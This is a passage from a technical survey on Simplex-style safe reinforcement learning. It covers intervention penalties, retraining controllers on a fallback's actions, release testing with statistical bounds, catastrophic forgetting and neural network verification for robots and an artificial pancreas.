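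A recent result is closer to Phan and colleagues' finding. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles while a filter corrected their actions. After the filter was removed, robots trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, all reached their goals, but 98.3% of the runs included a collision. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the policy also decides how long to wait before its next command. Removing the safety filter led to policies that needed more commands per run, and a reward designed to encourage stability could not make up for the loss.

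The policy's dependence on the filter matters less if the filter stays on, as it does in any Simplex system. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The policy does not need any information about the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses one filter for training and deployment, and the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections because it experiences the consequences of being corrected. *FAITH* likewise has no safety term in the task reward, so that safety and performance do not compete within one objective.

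These results weaken the case for a penalty, but there is still a case for one in a system that hands control back and forth. A filter's correction lasts one step, whereas a takeover on the rover lasted about 156 steps on average, or more than 15 seconds. A policy could learn to avoid that delay without a penalty if its training data included the reward lost during the whole takeover. Phan and colleagues' samples cover only one simulated step, so their method needs the penalty to account for that loss.

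The proof also describes the performance that learning can eventually reach, not the performance after a few thousand updates, and it requires the same filter in training and in use. If engineers widen a safety margin after an incident, or extend the recoverable region as Maderbacher and colleagues do, a policy trained under the old switch will encounter refusals that its training did not prepare it for.

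### How large the penalty should be

The penalty has to be large enough to change the policy's behavior but not so large that it makes the policy overcautious, and the range between can be narrow. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested fixed penalties on a simulated robot that has to press buttons. A penalty of −0.01 per intervention did not affect how often the policy needed the fallback. At −0.1, the policy learned to avoid the fallback above all else, and its task performance fell drastically.

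No single penalty works for every task, because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. The rover loses 61 points for each step it spends 3 m from its target. If a refused action ends the run, as it does in initial training, the policy also avoids all later losses. Without discounting, 328 such steps lose as many points as the penalty of 20,000, so a policy that would otherwise wander for the full 500 steps would score higher by driving at an obstacle. Discounting reduces this problem. Hamilton and colleagues avoided it on their pendulum by adding 5 points to every step's reward, which made most rewards positive and removed the incentive to end a run early.

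Whether caution hurts performance depends on the task. To balance a pendulum, the policy has to keep it near upright, which is also the safest position. But a robot taking the shortest way round an obstacle has to pass close to it. Markgraf and colleagues tested both kinds of task with penalty weights w between 0.1 and 2. On the navigation task, one of their two algorithms did slightly worse with every remedy for aliasing that they tried. Larger weights could also make performance much worse on the pendulum task, so the penalty needs tuning even where the safest position is also the goal.

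Gadipudi and colleagues also trained their three robots with an existing method that penalises both corrections and approaches to obstacles or other robots, and the robots became severely over-cautious. Adding these penalties to the algorithm reduced the share of runs with collisions after the filter's removal from 98.3% to 44.0%, but it also reduced the share of robots that reached their goals from 100% to 11.4%. Most robots failed to get through because every route in a crowded space leads close to an obstacle or another robot.

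Counting takeovers cannot reveal this fault, because a rover that never leaves its starting point triggers none. An engineer who raises the penalty until takeovers disappear also has to check that the policy still completes its task.

### What shadow mode cannot teach

Shadow-mode retraining needs a model of the plant to predict s′ and to decide whether the action was recoverable. If wet grass has doubled the rover's braking distance and the model doesn't account for it, the model will label some unrecoverable actions as recoverable, and the policy will earn normal rewards for them. More retraining then makes the policy match the switch's decisions more closely, including the wrong ones.

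Even one step can be hard to predict. The rover's state includes 32 distance readings, so the module has to predict each reading after the proposed movement. That is easy in a simulation with known obstacles, but a real rover would have to infer the obstacles' shapes from its current readings.

The method also covers only some of the states that matter. During a takeover, every sample starts from a state that the fallback has brought the plant to. The rover's fallback brakes, turns and drives away, so it yields many samples of slow movement near an obstacle and few of fast movement towards one. Collecting samples while the performance controller drives fills part of this gap. Phan and colleagues consider it an advantage that the samples are still concentrated in certain states, because retraining focuses on states near the switching boundary and near the plant's current position, whereas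 initial training starts each run from a random state.

But the module returns to the plant's real state after each simulated step, so it never follows the policy for two steps in a row. Once the policy regains control, it may reach states that no sample covers. Phan and colleagues already simulate the policy for ten steps on the pendulum to decide whether it may regain control. The same simulation could supply longer training sequences, though errors in the model would accumulate along them.

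Gadipudi and colleagues measured how missing states can lead to collisions. A safety filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the buffer contains hardly any. They replaced soft actor-critic with an algorithm that learns only from the actions the robots carried out, which avoids the aliasing problem, and the share of runs with a collision without the filter fell from 98.3% to 8.0%. But when they put 16 robots controlled by the same policy into one area, every run had a collision, because the buffer had no examples of such crowding. Adding artificial near-collision states to the training reduced this to 7.0% of runs, and runs with three robots had no collisions.

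Their analysis expresses coverage as a number C. The trained policy must not visit any set of states more than C times as often as the training data sample it. The upper limit on the probability of a collision is proportional to C, so it becomes useless if the policy often visits states that the data rarely include.

An engineer can add artificial states to shadow-mode retraining. The simulation can start from any state, such as a rover at top speed 0.42 m from an obstacle, and the takeover test can label the proposed action there without putting the real rover at risk. The model must be accurate in those states too, but the plant may never have visited them, so there may be no real data to check it against. Phan and colleagues would label such a sample with a reward, whereas Gadipudi and colleagues give the policy the filter's action to copy.

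## Retrain the controller on the fallback's own actions

While the fallback drives, it generates training data. Each step yields a state, a safe action and the state that the plant actually reached next. Because that next state isn't simulated, the data stay correct even where the plant model is wrong. On wet grass, the rover's braking samples contain its true deceleration, whereas shadow mode would use the dry-ground value. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, add Phan and colleagues' retraining module to a microgrid, a small local power network in which a neural network regulates the voltage. They prefer to retrain on the fallback's actions because this needs no simulation.

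### Plain imitation

The simplest way to use these data is supervised learning. An engineer collects pairs of states and fallback actions, (s, β(s)), and adjusts the policy's parameters θ to minimise the sum of ‖π_θ(s) − β(s)‖² over all pairs. This doesn't require a reward function or a penalty.

Phan and colleagues object that the policy may also learn to perform as poorly as the fallback. In their artificial pancreas, the fallback always gives zero insulin, so a policy that imitated it perfectly would stop dosing in every state that resembles the training data. The rover's fallback poses a different problem because it picks its new heading at random. If it avoided the same obstacle by turning 40 degrees left in half of the samples and 40 degrees right in the other half, the policy with the smallest squared error would average the two turns and steer straight at the obstacle.

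Two newer systems, both co-developed by Simplex co-inventor Lui Sha, record the fallback's actions only during takeovers and add them to the replay buffer with their rewards. The learning algorithm then estimates how valuable those actions are and can still find better ones.

### The SeC-Learning Machine

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) calls the performance controller the student and the fallback the teacher. The student trains in a simulator, then continues to learn on the real plant, where friction, delays and other conditions differ from the simulation.

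The switch reduces the plant's state to one number, V(s) = sᵀPs, where s is the vector of the plant's deviations from its target state and the matrix P weights them. V is 0 at the target and grows with distance from it. Cao and colleagues choose P so that every state with V(s) ≤ 1 satisfies the safety limits. These states form an ellipsoid called the *safety envelope*.

The student's action is the sum of two parts, a_learned + Fs. A neural network supplies a_learned. The other part, Fs, is a fixed linear controller that the designers calculate from a simplified model of the plant. A correction then has three steps:

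1. When V(s) reaches a threshold ε, which is below 1, the fallback takes over.
2. The fallback drives for a set dwell time of τ steps. At each step, the system writes a_teacher − Fs into the replay buffer in place of the network's own output.
3. After τ steps, control returns to the student.

The subtraction is necessary because the network controls only part of the action. If the fallback pushes a cart with 12 newtons and the linear controller would have pushed with 9, the buffer records 3. If the buffer recorded 12, the network would learn to add 12 to the linear controller's 9.

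The gap between ε and 1 allows V to rise temporarily while the fallback steers towards χs, a scaled-down copy of the takeover state s, with χ = 0.25 in the experiments. Cao and colleagues prove that the plant stays inside the envelope if (1 − χ)²cε + χ²ε ≤ 0.5, where c limits how far the fallback's own measure of distance may differ from V. With their value of c = 1.1, this holds for thresholds up to about 0.73. They use 0.6 on a simulated cart-pole and give both 0.6 and 0.65 for a walking robot. These values leave some margin for the state to overshoot the threshold before the switch reacts.

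### How long the fallback stays in charge

The dwell time lets the fallback bring the plant well inside the envelope, so that the student has room for further mistakes, and lets the system collect enough safe samples to correct the student.

Cao and colleagues calculate τ from the speed of the recovery. Let D be the fallback's measure of the squared distance to its goal, and D₀ its value at takeover. They prove that each step multiplies D by at most a factor λ < 1, so after n steps D is at most λⁿD₀. If the designer wants D to fall to δ or less, the dwell time must satisfy

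τ ≥ ln(δ/D₀) / ln λ, rounded up to a whole step.

With λ = 0.95, for example, D falls to a tenth of its initial value in 45 steps (ln 0.1 / ln 0.95 ≈ 44.9).

In both experiments, however, Cao and colleagues set τ to 10. Their appendix uses another letter for what appears to be λ and sets it to 0.95 for the cart-pole and 0.99 for the robot. Ten steps then guarantee that D falls by 40% on the cart-pole but by only 10% on the robot. The actual recovery may be much faster, since the formula describes the worst case. The formula also covers only the first purpose, because it doesn't include how many samples the student needs or how much it has learned.

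### Real-DRL

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) keeps the student and the teacher but changes how a takeover ends and how the student learns from it. Each monitored quantity must stay within a fixed distance of its target, and these safety limits form a box. The *self-learning space* is a smaller box inside it, with every limit multiplied by a factor η < 1. On the paper's cart-pole, the cart must stay within 1 m of the centre and the pole within 1 radian of upright, so with η = 0.7 the self-learning space ends at 0.7 m and 0.7 radians.

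The fallback takes over when the state reaches the edge of the self-learning space. The region between the two boxes is a buffer zone, needed because sensors, computers, communication and motors all take time to respond, so the fallback cannot reverse a dangerous movement at once. Computing time alone can be significant, because the fallback solves a set of matrix inequalities to obtain a control law for the current state. For a simulated four-legged robot with a control period of 33 ms, Mao and colleagues measured computing times of 14 ms on a desktop computer, 36 ms on a computer designed for robots and 150 ms on a Raspberry Pi.

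When the plant reaches the edge of the self-learning space, the fallback must keep it within the safety limits, use only permitted commands, and return it to that space in a finite number of steps. Mao and colleagues prove that their fallback does this if the model error stays below a known bound and the design parameters meet certain conditions. Their fallback also updates its plant model from the current state and adds a compensating command when the estimated model error exceeds the bound.

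One condition is that the takeover state lies inside the region where the fallback's control law has its guarantee, which is a box around the fallback's goal χs. If the safety limits have size 1, the takeover state is (1 − χ)η away from the goal. This distance is 0.49 for the cart-pole, whose box extends to 0.5. It is 0.51 for the simulated quadruped and 0.42 for the real one, but their boxes extend only to 0.3. The appendix also lists a smaller η for the real quadruped that meets this condition but violates the one limiting the model error. Mao and colleagues state that their parameters satisfy all the conditions, so some of these values may be misprints. With the values as published, the proof covers only the cart-pole.

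### Two buffers and a sampling rule

Real-DRL has two replay buffers, one for the student's own actions and one for the fallback's actions during takeovers. Both contain real next states and rewards from the same reward function.

The separation addresses a shortage of data. A plant spends little time near its limits, so random draws from a single buffer would seldom include a dangerous state. Real-DRL instead draws more of the fallback's samples when the plant is currently in danger. For a batch of L samples, the number from the fallback's buffer is

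min{L, ⌈L(ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂)⌉},

where the brackets mean rounding up, and the designer sets ρ₁ and ρ₂. V(s) = sᵀPs measures safety as before, with P now chosen so that the states with V below 1 form the largest ellipsoid within the safety limits. The rest of the batch comes from the student's buffer.

For a batch of 5 with ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, the formula gives 2.5 at V = 0.5. This rounds up to 3, so the algorithm learns from 3 fallback samples and 2 of the student's own. At V = 1, all 5 samples come from the fallback.

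The settings in the experiments make the rule behave quite differently:

| Setting | Batch size | V = 0 | V = 0.05 | V = 0.5 | V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = 0) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Cart-pole (ρ₁ = 10, ρ₂ = 0.1) | 512 | 52 | 308 | 512 | 512 |
| Simulated quadruped (ρ₁ = 0.01, ρ₂ = 0.05) | 512 | 26 | 26 | 29 | 31 |

On the cart-pole, the student learns only from the fallback's samples once V reaches 0.09. On the simulated quadruped, the fallback's share stays between 5% and 6% however dangerous the state is, so the quadruped experiment provides little evidence about the value of adjusting the share.

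Mao and colleagues update the student both during takeovers and while it is in control, whereas Phan and colleagues retrain only during takeovers. Mao's student may therefore have already changed one step after it regains control.

### Experiments with the fallback on

Cao and colleagues trained a cart-pole policy in a simulator with random pushes and varying friction. To imitate the move from simulation to reality, they then transferred it to a second simulation with friction outside the training range. They compared the trained policy unchanged, the same policy with continued learning but no fallback, and the full SeC-Learning Machine. They tested the learning systems after two, three, four and five episodes. The full system stayed inside the safety envelope each time, while the other two left it. Across five training runs, learning was also faster and steadier with the fallback than without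 it.

The policy had trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, but on a real quadruped it had to walk at 0.35 m/s. It also had to keep the robot's body within 0.12 m of a height of 0.24 m and stay within limits on speed and turning. Used alone, the trained policy broke the safety limits. The full system stayed within them in its first 15-second episode and in the later episodes that Cao and colleagues plotted.

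These results show that the fallback protects a plant while its policy learns, but not that the policy became safe, because the fallback was ready to step in throughout. The same is true of Real-DRL's most demanding test on the real quadruped. Mao and colleagues added noise to the policy's commands while also dropping a load of about 1.8 kg on the robot's back, pushing it from the side, or kicking it during a computing fault. The robot stayed safe in all three cases, though training had included none of these disturbances.

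A simulated course provides evidence about performance. The quadruped had to pass four waypoints on uneven ground with obstacles and patches of ice. Mao and colleagues tested each learning system after 4,500 training episodes:

| System | Result | Waypoints reached | Travel time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL (policy trained with a safety reward) | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL (the same plus a linear controller) | Collided | 1 | – | – |
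| Runtime assurance | Fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | Collided | 2 | – | – |
| Real-DRL's fallback alone | Finished | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | Finished | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

Real-DRL needed 18% less time and 19% less energy than its own fallback. This is the best evidence against the objection that a policy trained on the fallback's actions will perform no better than the fallback. The policy also learned from its own actions and from a reward for speed and low energy use, so it could surpass the fallback. However, the published results include only one run per system and no measure of variation.

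Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex design failed the course, but Real-DRL's better fallback may account for the whole difference in results. The table therefore does not show that Real-DRL's retraining is better. Real-DRL's fallback updated its model of the robot as the ground changed, while the fallbacks in Neural Simplex and the runtime assurance system used a fixed model. When Mao and colleagues gave their own fallback a fixed model, it could not keep the robot safe on stony ground either.

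### Experiments with the fallback off

Switching the fallback off shows what the policy itself has learned. Cao and colleagues did this on their real quadruped in the 20th episode, after about five minutes of total walking, and the robot walked safely without it. Mao and colleagues compared episodes 1 and 20 on the same model of robot and reached the same conclusion. Both results are video demonstrations, without failure counts over repeated trials.

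On the cart-pole, Mao and colleagues switched the fallback off in episodes 5 and 50, with five random starting states each time. By episode 5, the policy already kept the plant within its safety limits. By episode 50, it also brought the plant much closer to the target, and the fallback rarely intervened after that.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the fallback's samples, the student learned more slowly and less steadily, and its final score was lower. That score is the reward for a whole episode divided by the number of steps the student was in control, so it may include reward that the fallback earned.

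To test the sampling rule, Mao and colleagues trained one policy with the two buffers and the rule, and another with a single buffer, in an environment where 90% of cases were ordinary and 10% were unusual. In the unusual cases, with the fallback off, the policy trained with the rule was much safer. The single-buffer policy lacked both the separate buffers and the varying share, so the test doesn't show which of them helped. An engineer could find out by training a policy with a constant share drawn from the fallback's buffer, which would also be simpler to build.

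### Control returns because the state is safe

The SeC-Learning Machine returns control after τ steps, and Real-DRL returns it once the state is back in the self-learning space. Neither system first checks whether the policy has improved. In Phan and colleagues' pendulum and pancreas studies, the simulated return test does depend on the retrained policy.

A takeover in the SeC-Learning Machine is too short to change the policy much, but the policy regains control with the plant in a safer state. On the cart-pole, a ten-step takeover lasts a third of a second and adds about ten corrected samples, while each update draws 200 samples at random from the whole buffer. If the policy repeats its mistake, the fallback takes over again and adds a few more samples. The policy improves over many takeovers, so these systems suit plants that can tolerate frequent interruptions.

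Real-DRL can return control even sooner. It uses the same boundary for takeover and return, so the student may regain control just inside the boundary and cross it again at the next step.

### Why this worked when the pendulum test failed

In Phan and colleagues' pendulum test, policies trained on substituted actions failed in all 1,000 runs. Differences in the reward are probably the main reason the newer systems did better. In the pendulum test, the only penalty for a refused action was the end of the run, and substituting a safe action kept the policy from experiencing it.

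In Real-DRL's cart-pole experiment, the reward for each step is the decrease in a measure of the same form as V, minus a small penalty for using force. If the student lets this measure rise from 0.5 to 0.6, it loses 0.1 points, and the fallback gains 0.1 by reversing the change. The student's buffer therefore contains many small penalties for moving towards danger, so the algorithm can learn to avoid the boundary without samples of refused actions. The SeC-Learning Machine uses a similar reward, which compares V after each step with the value that the simplified model predicts for the linear controller alone.

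The data also differ, because in the pendulum test the fallback replaced one action at a time, and the policy then acted again from a state that was probably still close to the boundary. A takeover of several steps records more of the recovery, so the critic can learn that moving inwards leads to better rewards later. TRPO, one of the two algorithms in the pendulum test, had the further disadvantage of assuming that the actions in its training data came from the current policy. The other algorithm, DDPG, does not assume this, but it also failed.

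The SeC-Learning Machine's student had two more advantages over the pendulum policies, which started from scratch. It was already trained and had a built-in linear controller. But the linear controller cannot be essential, because Real-DRL's cart-pole student worked without one.

The tests also differed in strictness. In the pendulum test, a single unrecoverable action counted as a failure. Cao et al. and Mao et al. switched the fallback off in a few demonstrations and checked only whether the plant stayed within its safety limits. A policy that briefly enters an unrecoverable state but happens to get out again would fail the pendulum test but pass theirs. Measuring how much the choice of sample matters would require training the same policy both ways, with the same reward and fallback, and giving both versions the stricter test.

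The success may also not carry over to every fallback. On the cart-pole, the target is at the centre of the safe region, so the fallback's actions help with both the task and safety. Copying the fallback would help less on a rover whose fallback turns away at random, and even less on an artificial pancreas whose fallback stops giving insulin. A mismatch between safety and the task cannot explain the pendulum result, because an upright pendulum is also both safe and on target.

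If the fallback helps with the task, an engineer can use both methods. An algorithm such as DDPG can learn from a replay buffer that contains both the refused action with its penalty and the fallback's action with its real outcome.

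## Test the retrained controller before it regains control

Retraining can make the policy worse, whichever samples an engineer uses, and the return condition gives little protection against this. The rover's condition depends only on clearance, so the switch returns control even if the policy has deteriorated. The simulated test in the pendulum and pancreas studies runs the updated policy, but only for ten steps from the plant's current state.

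A release test runs a new version of the policy from many starting states before that version controls the plant. It measures how often the version would need the fallback and how well it does the task. The test takes longer than a takeover, since 1,000 simulated rover runs total about 147,000 steps and an average takeover lasts 156 steps. The rover doesn't have to wait, because an engineer can retrain and test a copy of the policy while the old version drives whenever the return condition holds, and install the copy only after it passes. The switch checks the actions of whichever version is driving.

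Phan and colleagues instead update the policy in place, so an untested version regains control after each takeover, and they measured the effect afterwards. A test result applies only to the parameters tested, so even one further update makes it out of date. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning a learned component's interface specifications together with the model and its training data, and test results need to be versioned with them too.

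### The rover after 71,000 updates

Phan and colleagues ran the rover with its switch and fallback from 10,000 random starting positions. The fallback took over in 456 runs and drove for 70,974 steps in total, with one update to the policy at each step. They then ran several versions of the policy without the switch or fallback, each from the same 1,000 starting positions. A run ended when the rover reached its target, proposed an unrecoverable action or used up 500 steps. For comparison, they gave the original policy additional ordinary training.

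| Version of the policy | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Timeouts | Targets reached | Average reward per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |
| 71,000 more ordinary steps | 108 | 224 | 668 | −12,448 |
| 1 million more ordinary steps | 108 | 78 | 814 | −9,485 |
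| 3 million more ordinary steps | 78 | 43 | 879 | −3,320 |

The fully retrained policy beat the original on every measure in the table. The version with 20,000 updates proposed unrecoverable actions in fewer runs than the original, but it timed out more often and earned less reward. The 21 penalties it avoided and the 7 extra targets it reached should have raised the average reward by 490 points. The average instead fell by 832 points, so the rover must have lost about 1,320 more points per run on ordinary steps, where the reward function penalizes distance from the target. The extra timeouts probably explain much of this loss, because a rover that spends 500 steps 5 m from its target loses 50,500 points. A partly retrained policy can thus be safer but less useful than the original, and an engineer who counted only takeovers would miss the drop in performance.

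Ordinary training was much less effective than retraining. Three million more steps reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable action only from 100 to 78. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the retraining samples containing more unrecoverable actions. Counting only updates exaggerates retraining's advantage. The retrained policy received a fortieth as many updates as the policy trained for three million more steps, but its 1.4 million new samples amounted to roughly half as much new experience.

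Each row of the table describes one policy from one training process. During ordinary training, timeouts rose from 35 to 224 before falling again, so a policy's quality can depend heavily on when training stops. Training and testing also used the same 12 obstacles in the same places. Phan and colleagues say the original policy performs well, though not perfectly, on obstacle fields that were not used in training, but they give no counts.

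### The artificial pancreas

In the pancreas experiment, Phan and colleagues stopped the initial training early, after 107,000 steps, to represent a policy whose training data do not match the patient. This partly trained policy reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, after 217 steps on average. The retrained policy never reached one and completed all 500 steps every time. "Unrecoverable" here means dangerously low blood sugar, so the count leaves out the opposite hazard of withholding insulin too long.

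The average reward per run nearly tripled, from 824 to 2,402. The reward per step rose only from 3.8 to 4.8, so most of the increase came from longer runs.

The retraining figures seem inconsistent. Phan and colleagues report 61 updates, but they also report that 250 of the first 400 runs led to a takeover and retraining, and that no later run did. Under their rule, the policy receives an update at every step that the fallback drives, so 250 runs with a takeover should have produced at least 250 updates. The 61 may be a count of something else, or one of the figures may be wrong. The test results do not depend on the number of updates, but the study does not prove that 61 are enough.

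### What 1,000 runs can prove

Phan and colleagues left statistical bounds to future work, but we can calculate some from their counts. If p is the probability that a run from a random start contains an unrecoverable action, the chance of seeing no unrecoverable actions in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% at p = 0.3%, so a result like the pancreas policy's excludes failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n runs give an upper bound of 3/n at that confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

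The retrained rover failed in 8 of 1,000 runs. The exact 95% interval for its failure rate is 0.35% to 1.57%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.44%, which is the figure comparable with the pancreas policy's 0.3%. The rover would not pass a release rule that required a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, even though its measured rate is 0.8%. If it kept failing at that rate, it would need about 7,000 runs to show that it meets the limit.

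The runs have to be independent, and choosing their starting states at random makes them so. The steps within a run are not independent, so 1,000 runs of 500 steps count as 1,000 tests, not 500,000.

Repeated testing also weakens the bound. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. If an engineer tests up to 14 such policies and releases the first to pass, the chance of releasing one is 51%. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using one portion of the data to choose a candidate and the other to test it against the existing policy. An engineer who tests several candidates on the second portion should also divide the permitted 5% error among them.

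Averages need wider margins than counts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which tests language models before release, describes two bounds for an average. Student's t-test is exact only if the sum of the measurements follows a normal distribution, so it may be inaccurate for the rover's rewards, which include rare losses of 20,000 points. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity with known limits, but it often gives a wide margin. If a rover run can earn from about −90,000 to 10,000 points, the margin for 1,000 runs is about 3,900 points. The drop after 20,000 updates was only 832 points, so a test based on this inequality would not show whether the policy had become worse.

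All these bounds apply only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose 2% of the rover's runs are on wet grass, the policy fails in half of those, and the test included none. Those failures add one percentage point to the failure rate that the test could not detect. If a share w of real runs is in untested conditions, every one of those runs might fail, so a bound of 0.3% becomes 0.3% × (1 − w) + w, which is 2.3% for w = 2%. More test runs on dry ground cannot bring this bound below 2%, so the engineer has to test on wet grass or keep the new version off it.

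### Check for forgetting

A lower total can also include new failures. The rover's unrecoverable runs fell from 100 to 79 after 20,000 updates. The retrained policy may have corrected 21 failures and caused none, or it may have corrected all 100 and failed from 79 starting positions that it used to handle. Because both versions started from the same positions, a paired comparison can distinguish these cases, but Phan and colleagues do not publish the numbers for it. The standard method, McNemar's test, uses only the starting positions where the two versions had different outcomes. If retraining made no real difference, a split as uneven as 21 to 0 would occur about once in a million experiments, and one at least as uneven as 100 to 79 about 13% of the time.

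A neural network can lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. The tasks differed only in the angle of the parking space. Cars trained with PPO, an algorithm that discards its samples after each round of updates, lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking as soon as the second task began.

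Cars trained with soft actor-critic, which learns from a replay buffer, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. The buffer held one million samples, so by then new samples had replaced half of those from perpendicular parking. Retraining the rover could push out its original samples in the same way. The rover's task stayed the same throughout, which should make forgetting less severe, but it is unclear by how much. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody has yet measured how forgetting depends on task similarity.

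One remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. It adds a term (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)² to the training objective, where θ*_i is a parameter's old value, F_i estimates its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nolle and colleagues tried this with PPO on cars that learned four tasks in sequence. Without the penalty, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the best settings, it still fell by 0.76. Mixing the tasks at random during training worked much better, and the cars did about as well on each task as cars trained on that task alone. Mixing requires knowing the tasks in advance, but an engineer retraining a controller at least knows the old tasks and can keep samples from them.

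Safety training may make forgetting worse. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), algorithms that limit safety violations forgot more than the others. Combining elastic weight consolidation with a safety penalty gave the lowest safety cost and little forgetting, but it also reduced the reward. In *RL's Razor* (2025), reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised learning in language models and simulated robot tasks. The amount of forgetting was closely related to how far the new policy's choices moved from the old one's. Plain imitation of the fallback is supervised learning, so it probably carries a greater risk of forgetting than reinforcement learning.

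The direct check is to rerun old scenarios. A test set for the rover could contain every state that led to a takeover and a random sample of starts that the previous version handled well. The engineer has to run the final version on all of them. *DreamTest* (2026), a method that searches for situations in which a trained policy fails, warns that failures recorded during training become outdated because the policy has since changed. It therefore reruns each situation with the final policy, and it counts only new failures so that a search gets no credit for repeating known ones.

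In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how much one retrained part can change a whole system. Their simulated two-armed robot inserts a peg into a hole in four phases (reach, grasp, lift and place), each with its own neural controller. Replacing only the reach controller had effects on the whole task's success rate ranging from a drop of 59 percentage points to a gain of 55. Engineers should therefore test a Simplex system's new policy with the switch and fallback as well as alone, because the policy may cause takeovers in states where the fallback performs badly.

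To save time, Qin and colleagues first tested each new controller alone and reran the full task only when its result was close to the old controller's. Over 48 updates, this led to the right decision in 81% of cases, with half the testing needed to rerun the full task every time. Rerunning it every time was right in 75% of cases, since a full test with too few runs can also be wrong. They also tried a shortcut, comparing the controllers' actions on recorded data, but it failed to identify the best controller. The distance between an old and a new policy may indicate forgetting, as *RL's Razor* suggests, but it cannot replace test runs.

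### Estimate performance from logged data

If no simulator is accurate enough, an engineer can try to estimate the new policy's performance from logs of the old one, a method called *off-policy evaluation*. The usual estimator weights each logged run by the probability that the new policy would have chosen the logged actions, divided by the probability that the old policy chose them. The weighted average of the logged rewards estimates the new policy's expected reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to use such an estimate as a condition for deployment. A narrow confidence interval above the old policy's expected reward supports release, while a wide one means the data are insufficient for a decision.

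Intervals are likely to be wide for a controller that acts many times per run, because each run's weight is a product over all its steps. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to choose the logged action at every step, a rover run of 147 steps gets a weight of 1.1^147, or about 1.2 million. A few such runs then dominate the average. A more basic problem is that the rover's policy always gives the same action in the same state. If the new version would have accelerated slightly less, the log contains no example of that choice for the estimator to weight. To supply such examples, the old policy would have to vary its actions at random on the real plant, which would reduce performance.

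Recent applications are mostly outside robotics. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) trains a policy on one part of the logged data, requires a high-confidence lower bound on its value to exceed a threshold, and checks the result on a second part. *PERRY* (2025) builds confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data, which might suit a plant with little logged data and an imperfect simulator.

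The release rule in *SNPL* (2025) would work with any of these measurements. It accepts a candidate only if the lower confidence bounds on all required improvements are above zero, and otherwise keeps the existing policy. If the rule had required improvements in takeovers and average reward, it would have rejected the policy the rover had after 20,000 updates.

### Verify or repair the updated network

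Formal verification covers every state in a region instead of a sample. Some tools analyse the network alone, for instance to prove that no input in a given range produces an output outside given limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks on which such tools competed, including networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems (1,000 to 4,000 parameters), an aircraft collision-avoidance network (13,000) and an image classifier (138 million). These sizes are weak evidence of how much a tool can prove, since some tasks for the image classifier change only a single pixel.

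The rover's network is small by these standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units and about 6,700 parameters. But a proof about the network alone does not show where the rover will go. To show that, a tool has to track the network and the plant together over many steps, and its estimate of the states the plant can reach usually grows with each step.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six tools on 12 problems of this kind. The plants had 2 to 12 state variables, the time horizons were 10 to 50 steps, and the controllers were small, such as five layers of 20 units or layers of 100, 100 and 20. The required property holds in eight of the problems. Their own tool did best, proving the property in six of them in between half a second and 14 minutes. No tool succeeded on a quadrotor or on a spacecraft that has to dock. The rover is well outside this range,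 with 36 state variables, including its distance readings, and runs of about 147 steps. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) also lists scalability as an open problem, along with the limited range of properties that engineers can express.

Retraining usually changes every parameter, which invalidates the old proof, but reusing parts of that proof would save time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) mentions several methods that do this for modified networks, two of which transfer earlier case distinctions or bounds by rules of thumb. Its own method reuses results only while the network stays the same. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) studies *templates*, ranges of values at an intermediate layer for which a tool has already proved that the rest of the network gives a safe output. A template depends only on the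 layers after it, so it should remain valid if retraining changes only the earlier layers. The tool would still have to check that the new outputs of those earlier layers fall within the template.

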